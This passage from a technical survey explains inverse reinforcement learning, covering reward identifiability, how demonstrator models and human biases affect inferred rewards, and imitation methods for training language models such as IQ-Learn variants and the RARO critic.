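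The explanation is less settled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to SAC's entropy bonus, which they argue leaves a trace of the training environment in the learned reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou attribute it to the extra variance that comes from training on old data. The experiments support the recipe, but they don't distinguish between these two causes.

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) describe transfer as still unreliable when a learner meets a new combination of dynamics and goal. Their method trains one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that a learner can recombine them. It outperformed earlier methods in simulated control and robotics tasks, with limited supervision from the new setting.

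### What each demonstrator model leaves undetermined

A learner can infer a reward only by assuming some demonstrator model, a link between what the demonstrator wants and what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what the three most common models leave undetermined, even with unlimited data:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions that lead to the highest possible total reward.
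- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.
- A maximum causal entropy demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy described earlier.

The behaviour of either a Boltzmann-rational or a maximum causal entropy demonstrator determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, which means changing the rewards for particular outcomes without changing the average reward of any action. In the original two-door building, door A never leads to the empty room, so the reward for going through door A and finding the room empty could be a million without affecting the robot's behaviour. Once someone swaps the rooms, the robot receives that reward on every trip through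 door A.

Rescaling is not on this list, because a learner that knows $\beta$ can infer the scale of the reward from the demonstrator's mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the river road's advantage of 1.10 would make the courier choose it nine times as often as the bridge, instead of three times. An optimal courier would take the river road every morning in both cases.

An optimal demonstrator therefore reveals much less. Its behaviour is consistent with any reward that makes the same actions optimal. Suppose there is also a mountain road that takes 60 minutes. If the demonstrator takes the river road every morning for a month, we can't tell whether the mountain road is the second-best choice, the worst or somewhere in between.

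Such ambiguity matters for some uses more than others, because a wrong reward can be good enough for imitation but not for finding out what a person wants. Skalse and Abate make this precise by grouping all the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward in a group leads to the same result.

| Assumed demonstrator | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy, new environment |
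|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy | Determined | Determined | Not guaranteed |
| Optimal, uses every optimal action | Determined | Usually not determined | Not guaranteed |
| Optimal, may leave some optimal actions out | Not determined | Not determined | Not guaranteed |

A learner that cannot carry out the best policy, like the robot that stacked blocks too slowly, needs a ranking of the remaining policies to choose the one the demonstrator would prefer.

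In the last row of the table, the zero reward fits the recordings again. If the courier uses every optimal road some of the time, the courier's absence from the bridge shows that the bridge is worse. But if the courier might be ignoring an equally good road, the recordings are also consistent with a courier who has no preference between roads.

Skalse and Abate also measure how serious the remaining ambiguity is. Subtracting one reward from another would be misleading, because doubling a large reward changes the numbers a great deal but leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same state are nearly equal but lead to opposite behaviour. Their STARC metrics remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, then put both rewards on a common scale before comparing them. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other reduces performance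 only slightly, while a large distance means that the reduction could be large.

By this measure, the two noisy demonstrator models leave no ambiguity in the environment where the demonstrations took place. But this result assumes the demonstrator model is correct, and it doesn't carry over to an environment with different dynamics.

### Demonstrations in several environments

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to record the same demonstrator in more than one environment. A robot that uses door A in the original building and door B after the swap cannot be pursuing a reward for door A. The courier's drive over the empty bridge on a public holiday would have given the same kind of evidence.

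Amin and Singh imagined an experimenter who arranges a maze, watches the demonstrator solve it and then rearranges it. If the experimenter can use any environment, a small number of them is enough to remove all the ambiguity about the reward that experiments can remove. When only certain environments are possible, picking the most informative one each time gives nearly as much information as possible from a fixed number of trials.

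Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrators maximise reward plus an entropy bonus (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021). The environments can differ in their dynamics or in how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future. Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave the exact condition under which two environments are enough (*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

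In each environment, some changes to the reward cannot be detected from behaviour because they amount to shaping there. With both environments, a change is undetectable only if it amounts to shaping in both. Adding a constant is always undetectable, and the condition is that no other change is.

These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the results can fail badly with a finite number of recordings. They took the two-state environment where actions make no difference and added a second one where, in state 0, one action slightly raises the probability of staying there. The exact condition now holds, however small the effect.

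In practice, sampling noise hides the effect. If the demonstrator wants to be in state 1, a learner can infer the reversed reward, a penalty for state 1, because it fits the recordings from both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do determine the next state, this learner tries to avoid state 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle, $\theta$, that measures how different two environments are in the reward changes they hide. If the demonstrators come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward in both environments, the loss in any new environment is at most

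$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the possible loss.

The constants can make this guarantee very weak. With the usual entropy bonus, one factor in the bound is the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$. For four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case and that better constants may be possible.

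Their experiments show the same pattern on a more practical scale. They recorded demonstrators in two grid environments where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra cell, north in one and east in the other. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and in still air with the actions relabelled. Stronger wind made the two training environments differ more, and the reward transferred better. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, which would be a lot for a human to provide.

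Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that even a reward learned in a single environment works approximately in others that are similar enough. Reusing a reward on a slightly heavier robot is therefore safer than reusing it in a building with different doors.

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, the choice of environment matters more than the number of recordings. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment. This suits cases where changing the environment is easier than getting another demonstration from a skilled operator. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction.

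Their learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then finds the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstrations there. The courier's trainee would therefore request a morning with an empty bridge rather than another weekday.

Villin and colleagues proved that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with the number of rounds $n$, however many environments there are. For an environment outside that set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner requests. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

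The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, with a known amount of randomness. If the demonstrator is less competent than the learner assumes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap.

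## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

People misjudge, forget and put things off, so what they do is an imperfect guide to what they want. A learner that copies them also copies their mistakes. To do better, it has to identify those mistakes, which it can't do from a record of their behaviour alone, even a complete one.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano made this argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He began by assuming away the practical difficulties, giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. For the courier, the table covers public holidays, widened bridges and ships' horns, so it has none of the gaps that caused trouble in earlier sections. It also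 contains the courier's answers to questions, because hearing a question is an observation.

The argument has four steps:

1. A perfectly accurate model of a person predicts exactly what the person would do.
2. A system that acts on those predictions makes the same decisions as the person, and no better ones.
3. To make better decisions, the system must depart from the table in some places and follow it in others.
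4. The table doesn't mark which entries are mistakes, so the system needs a separate model of how the person falls short of their goals.

Any improvement on the person's decisions therefore comes from the model of mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair". A perfect copy could still be useful, for instance because it works faster or never gets tired, but it would also take the courier's pointless detours.

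Christiano also argued that mistakes are hard to model well. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what we mean when we ask what the courier wants.

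A learner also cannot fit this model in the usual way, by improving its predictions, because a model that treats the detour as a mistake predicts it as well as one that treats it as a preference.

Christiano accepted that a simple model of mistakes is good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving to a destination. He doubted such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour easier to predict, but thought progress in cognitive science might only show that the question of what people want is badly defined.

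### One courier, three accounts

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved a theorem about this problem. They model a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner knows the policy perfectly and must infer which planner and reward function produced it.

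Suppose the river road takes 16 minutes, the bridge takes 20, and the courier always takes the river road. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward, river road | Reward, bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | −16 | −20 | River road |
| Picks the lowest reward | 16 | 20 | River road |
| Takes the river road whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | River road |

The first courier wants to save time and does it well. The second wants to waste time but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The third has no goal and acts out of habit.

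Recordings from several environments reduced the ambiguity about the reward in the previous section, but they don't help here. If the town widens the bridge, the crossing drops to 10 minutes and the courier switches to it. The first planner now picks −10 over −16, and the second picks 10 over 16. The habit becomes "take the river road if the bridge needs more than 16 minutes, and the bridge otherwise". All three accounts still fit the courier's behaviour, and the same construction works for any policy and any reward function.

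A learner that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee a small loss either. Suppose each road's reward can be anything between −1 and 1. The learner can then lose up to 2 points by choosing the wrong road. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst case. This is a small instance of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. Mindermann and Armstrong apply this theorem to their problem.

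### Why the simplest account is not the right one

The second and third couriers are absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong found that we can't rule them out by choosing the simplest account that fits. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward.

A program for the correct account runs its planner on its reward to produce the courier's policy. With a few more lines, we can turn this program into a planner that follows the same policy under any reward, and pair that planner with a reward of zero. The habit account is therefore at most a few lines longer than the correct one. The backwards account is about as short, because it only adds two minus signs to the correct one.

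A habit covering every possible morning can have a short description, even though a list of turns would be much longer than "minimise minutes". The program for the habit can work out the fastest road and take it. This is the same calculation the first courier does, but the program doesn't treat speed as something the courier wants.

So far this shows only that the bad accounts are about as simple as the correct one. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the correct account is more complex, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour includes the prices people offered, but a correct account must also specify how much of each price came from this bias, and do the same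 for every other bias in every situation.

People disagree about these judgements. In studies that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. But this part of the case is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined the correct account. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest, but only if we already knew which account was correct.

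### Assumptions that could settle it

The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. A learner with a few of them built in might infer the rest from data. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the backwards courier.

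Other kinds of evidence can help, but they need assumptions too. We could ask the courier about the detour, but we would have to decide when to believe the answer. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Tasks with a known goal are more promising, though someone still has to tell the learner what the goal is. If the courier wants to win a race and still takes the detour, the detour is probably a mistake, and the learner can look for similar mistakes on ordinary mornings.

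Another approach treats biases as shortcuts that make good use of limited thinking time, which would narrow down the possible planners. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Mistakes as random noise

The most popular assumption about mistakes is the Boltzmann model from the previous section, also called noisy rationality. Written out in full, it is

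$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

As before, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimal.

With two options, only the difference in value matters. If the river road is $\Delta$ minutes faster than the bridge and the courier cares only about time, the chance of taking it is $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$:

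| $\beta$ | River road 4 minutes faster | River road 1 minute faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 88% |

Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is plausible for many simple decisions.

The model also lets a learner outperform the demonstrator. If the courier takes the river road on 88 per cent of mornings, the learner infers that this road is better and treats the other 12 per cent as slips. By always taking the river road, it saves 4 minutes on each of the other mornings, or about 29 seconds a day on average. It doesn't need the right value of $\beta$ to do this. If it assumed 1 instead of 0.5, it would infer a gap of 2 minutes instead of 4 and still choose the same road.

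A Boltzmann-rational person is never more likely to choose the worse of two options than the better one. If a bias makes someone choose the worse option most of the time, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that they prefer it.

### Procrastination read as a preference

Skalse and Abate (2024) use a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising gives $-16$, and the benefits, which come one step later, give $30$. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. Many behavioural experiments suggest this fits people better than the exponential discounting used so far, which multiplies by the same factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

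At the start, buying a membership and using it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is still worth 0, so the person goes home.

Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that never causes such a reversal. A learner that assumes exponential discounting has to explain both buying the gym membership and staying home in the evening with one consistent set of preferences. It might conclude that the person likes owning a membership and dislikes exercise. An assistant acting on this conclusion would renew the membership every year and never suggest going to the gym.

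More data can make the error worse. Suppose a learner ignores discounting, assumes Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 1$, and starts with even odds on whether exercising is worth 1 point more or 1 point less than going home. Each evening at home multiplies the odds that exercising is worth less by $e$, and each evening at the gym divides them by $e$. If the person stays at home on seven evenings out of ten, the odds that they prefer staying at home become $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. But without discounting, the person's own rewards favour exercise by 14 points.

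Calling this a mistake treats one of the person's conflicting preferences as the right one. They want to exercise before buying the membership and want to go home afterwards. Skalse and Abate point out that there is no unambiguous best policy for someone whose preferences change in this way. They also prove that, in general, the behaviour of someone who doesn't discount exponentially contains too little information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

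A learner can try to infer the bias and the preference together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered possible agents that differ in their preferences, beliefs, noise levels and strength of discounting, and in whether they foresee their own temptations. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An agent that doesn't foresee temptation would do this even if it preferred the café, while one that does might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

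In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model that assumed fixed preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, the human result is consistent with an even split. Evans and colleagues' first experiment is stronger evidence that people allow for temptation when they infer preferences, because participants who had seen the agent choose the café on earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation for a visit to the doughnut shop.

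This approach doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. All the agents that Evans and colleagues considered try to get what they like, and none consistently chooses what it likes least, so the choice of candidate agents already includes the normative assumption the theorem requires.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this for the three standard demonstrator models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They worked out when a learner with unlimited data would still find a reward that gives the same best policies as the true one, or the same ranking of all policies.

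| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

If the learner only needs the best policy, the courier's mistakes therefore don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, provided that the best road remains the most common choice. The procrastinator doesn't meet this condition, at least if we judge by undiscounted rewards.

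In their longer 2024 analysis, Skalse and Abate proved that under all three models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics can lead to a very different reward. In the two-door building from the previous section, for example, the charging room behind door A gives a reward of 1, and the room behind door B is empty. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.90 but the learner uses 0.91. The learner can add a shaping reward of 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 for taking door B and −1,000 for leaving the empty room. With a factor of 0.91, the discounted penalty cancels the bonus exactly, so the new reward still fits the behaviour. With 0.90, a trip through door B is worth 910 − 900 = 10, while a trip to the charger is worth 0.9. Anyone who optimises this reward with the demonstrator's real discount factor will keep visiting the empty room.

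A learner that prefers small rewards would never choose a reward with a thousand points in it. The theorem shows that fitting the behaviour doesn't rule out such errors, but it doesn't show that they are likely. A related result by Skalse and Abate has a similar limitation. They showed that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, but their proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent between their options.

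Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model steadily improves the inference. They checked their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

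Chan and colleagues measured the effects of particular biases, such as optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and short-sightedness. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function isn't available to check the learner's conclusions against. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias but only roughly how strong it was gave better results than assuming noise.

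They also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the learner has the right model of the bias. Suppose that, in the gym example, the person doesn't foresee giving up, and the learner knows the costs and the discounting rule but not the value $B$ of the benefits. Buying the membership means that −1 − 16/2 + $B$/3 is above 0, so $B$ is more than 27. Going home afterwards means that −16 + $B$/2 is below 0, so $B$ is less than 32. Someone who didn't discount at all would buy the membership and exercise, which would show only that $B$ is more than 17.

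In small random environments, every bias except loss aversion improved inference at some strength when the learner knew the bias exactly. Knowing it exactly is hard with real people, who have several biases at once.

### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody can write down the right model of mistakes, a learner might infer it from the demonstrations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a graduate student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes random noise can't determine whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

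Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, with a reward function as its input and a policy as its output. Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's result, they also needed assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. When they assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before adjusting it to fit the demonstrations.

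They tested these methods on simulated demonstrators moving around grids with rewards on a few squares. The table shows the results for a procrastinator who doesn't foresee their own changes of mind. The first column of figures shows the share of the maximum reward that the learner could earn by optimising its inferred reward. The second shows how often it correctly predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

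| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn planner and reward, starting near optimal | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn planner and reward from scratch | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Assume near-optimal planning, calculated exactly | 96.1% | 24.9% |

Learning everything from scratch gave the best predictions and an almost worthless reward. This is what Christiano's argument would lead us to expect, since prediction doesn't separate the goal from the mistakes. The method with the worst predictions recovered the most useful reward, even though it assumed that the procrastinator was close to optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that such an assumption can succeed here because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. (Many squares also have several equally good actions, which keeps all of the prediction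 scores low.)

Averaged over 12 demonstrators, the two methods that learned the planner with an extra assumption obtained 89.5 and 86.4 per cent of the maximum reward. Using the same kind of network but assuming Boltzmann noise gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming optimality gave 67.0. Learning the bias helped, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighed the benefit. An exact planner obtained 98.1 per cent for an optimal demonstrator, about 10 points more than the neural ones, but only 8.7 per cent for a purely Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose choices are noisy. The disadvantage of using a neural planner therefore depends heavily on the demonstrator.

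### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that infers a goal can pursue it more skilfully than the demonstrator did. This can help in cases like the block-stacking robot, where the closest copy was useless. Whether the result is an improvement depends on the assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes.

One approach is to rank the demonstrations. A person puts several recordings in order from worst to best, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives better recordings higher totals. A common choice is to apply the Boltzmann formula to comparisons, so that the probability of ranking recording $j$ above recording $i$ is

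$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards of the two recordings. Suppose the courier makes three trips that take 30, 25 and 20 minutes, and ranks the fastest one highest. A learner that infers "fewer minutes is better" can then look for a 16-minute route that appears in none of the recordings.

The demonstrator here can be bad at the task, even systematically, as long as whoever ranks the attempts can recognise a better one. The method assumes that people may act badly but judge attempts correctly, apart from occasional random errors. It also assumes that more of whatever made the best recording better than the others would be an improvement. If the courier drove at 20, 25 and 30 miles per hour and ranked the fastest trip highest, the learner might infer that 90 would be better still.

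*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers a plan from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model is given the demonstrations and proposes explanations as short Python programs. A program might specify that the robot should put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if the program described the goal. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats. In a new scene, the robot makes a new plan from the best program instead of replaying the recorded movements.

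The score uses the Boltzmann model twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the movements that carry it out. A strategy with many efficient ways to succeed counts as better than one that works only with a lucky movement. The planner also generates strategies that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. A detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available and would otherwise have been better. Similarly, if most efficient movements would have tilted a mug but it stays upright all the way to the coaster, the demonstrator probably meant to keep it upright.

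Zandonati and colleagues compared the method with a version that relied on the vision-language model's own reasoning, without the rationality score. Given three demonstrations of each of 25 simulated object-arranging tasks, the method succeeded in new scenes 59 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent without the score. On 10 harder tasks that also required counting or conditional rules, the success rates were 24 per cent with the score and 14 per cent without it.

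They then used four long tasks recorded on a real robot arm. Human judges found that the method had inferred the correct program for three of the four, even from a single demonstration. Its plans met the demonstrator's goal in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the rationality score, the rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. These figures are for the plans only, and the physical robot also failed at times because it missed or dropped objects. The experiments did not test whether the robot outperformed the person, although a robot that plans for itself can leave out the person's wasted movements.

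The method can discard a wasted movement only if it looks like random noise. If the courier's detour is just an old habit, the method would still treat it as strong evidence that the courier wants to go by the river, because the direct road was available every morning.

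## Language models trained on human examples

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the text up to that point, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the model adds "blue" after "The colour of the sky is", the next state is the same text with "blue" on the end. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker.

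Developers use human text in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of questions with good answers. Both stages minimise the log loss, so both are behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) make this connection for fine-tuning in *InverseRLignment*, showing that minimising the log loss token by token is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over whole responses, with the demonstrator's distribution first.

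### Where the comparison is loose

A robot's designers may not know exactly how the world will respond to its movements, but a language model's environment only adds the chosen token to the text, so its dynamics are known and deterministic. Developers can therefore generate as many of the model's own trajectories as they can pay for, without a simulator or a physical robot, though they still lack the reward function.

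The state also contains everything written so far, so a model that matches how often each pair of state and token occurs also matches the distribution of whole texts. This wasn't true in the example of two delivery runs a day, where the courier and the trainee had identical occupancy measures but their days differed, because the state left out the earlier run.

On the other hand, a model cannot take a token back. After a mistake, it can never return to exactly the state it would otherwise have reached, as Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suggest this is why practice added little to task performance in their experiments. An earlier method, SequenceMatch, gave the model an extra action that deletes the previous token.

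The biggest difference is the demonstrator. The courier was one person with a fairly steady purpose, whereas a pretraining collection contains textbooks, advertisements, quarrels and dialogue for fictional murderers, which no single reward function explains. Cloning fits the whole mixture, and the model uses the text so far to predict what sort of author is writing. Fine-tuning then makes one sort of author, the helpful assistant, much more likely. This assistant is usually a composite of many writers, some of whom may be other language models.

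The writers also knew things that their text doesn't contain. For example, someone reporting last night's football score had seen the match. A model that clones such reports learns that a score comes next and may produce one even when it has no information about the game, much as the deaf trainee copied the courier's choices without hearing the ship's horn.

### More from the same demonstrations

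Training with the log loss minimizes a KL divergence whose first argument is the demonstrator's distribution, so a model that can't fit all the demonstrations exactly spreads its probability widely, including to answers that few demonstrators would give. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* for reversing the order of the KL divergence. The reversed divergence concentrates the model on the most typical answers, which helps only if those answers are good.

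The reversed divergence requires the probability that the demonstrators would have written the model's answer, which nobody can calculate. GAIL gets round this with a separate discriminator. Xiao and colleagues build the classifier out of the language model itself. Its score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + c$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier version of the model, and $\beta$ and $c$ are constants. Training raises the score of the demonstrations and lowers the score of answers that the earlier version wrote. It needs no separate discriminator and no reinforcement learning, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

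Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn, the method that learns only a $Q$ function. For each demonstrated token, their version minimises

$$\lambda\big(V(s) + \ln\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \ln\pi(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the ordinary log loss. The expression in brackets is the reward that the model implies for that token, calculated as in IQ-Learn, where $V$ is again the value of a state. The method is therefore cloning plus a penalty on squared rewards, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain fine-tuning.

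Computing the values $V$ doesn't require another network, because a language model already computes a raw score for every token before turning the scores into probabilities. If we treat those scores as $Q$, then $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain $V$, because adding 5 to every score raises $V$ by 5 without changing any probability. The penalty ties the value of $V$ at each position to its value at the next.

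Suppose there is no discounting and the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, so the log loss is 0.69. If $V$ is 3 before the token and 2.31 after it, the implied reward is 3 − 0.69 − 2.31 = 0 and there is no penalty. If $V$ stays at 3, the implied reward is −0.69, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.05. Because the penalty links the values before and after each token, later tokens affect what the model learns about earlier ones.

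Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this on summarising, translation and school mathematics, using models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Task scores rose slightly, and the answers became noticeably more varied. On the smallest sets of news summaries, cloning got worse as training went on, while the new method didn't. The new method also added little computing time. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for cloning and 451 for GAIL, and generating fresh text for practice would have added another 443. GAIL worked on one family of models only when it started from a cloned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on the other.

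Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the implied reward tracked the quality of an answer, after mixing some of the model's own text into training. The rank correlation was up to 0.65 with the standard scores for summaries, 0.43 with those for translations and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. For cloning, it was close to zero on all three tasks. But the scores for summaries and translations count words or letter sequences shared with a human-written reference, so they also measure imitation. The correlation was weakest on mathematics, where success depends least on sounding like the demonstrator. The researchers think this is because the mathematics score depends only on the final number, so most of the text is irrelevant to it.

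### RARO: a critic that compares answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but demonstrations often contain only the answer. A published poem, for instance, comes without the poet's discarded drafts. To clone such answers, a reasoning model would need the probability of reaching answer $a$ to question $q$ by any route:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

Here $z$ is the working, and there are far too many possible versions of it to add up. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a learned reward instead. They presented their method, RARO, at the ICML conference in 2026. As in GAIL, a policy and a critic train against each other, but the critic compares two answers instead of judging one. A single language model plays both roles. Each round has five steps:

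1. Take a batch of questions with their expert answers, and have the policy write 16 attempts at each question.
2. Show the critic each attempted answer, without its working, beside the expert's. The critic reasons in writing, then picks the one it takes for the expert's or declares a tie.
3. Give the policy a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Give the critic a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 in the poetry task) and 0 otherwise. Half of its practice pairs contain answers from earlier rounds.
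5. Update the shared model by reinforcement learning on both sets of rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

A critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average, while declaring a tie earns it 0.55, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure. This option matters most when training is going well, because GAIL's discriminator can then only guess, while RARO's critic can declare a tie, which gives the policy a steady 0.6. In one run, the critic was declaring ties in about 70 per cent of comparisons after 150 training steps.

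Cai and colleagues used three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one, and treated the original poem as the expert's answer.

The table compares RARO with ordinary fine-tuning and three other ways of using the same demonstrations. In "invented working", the untrained model makes up reasoning for each expert answer and is then trained to imitate both. Iterative DPO trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own. "Likelihood reward" uses reinforcement learning to favour working that makes the expert's answer more probable. The last row shows a model trained with a program that checks its answers. The Countdown model has 1.5 billion parameters and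 the others have 7 billion.

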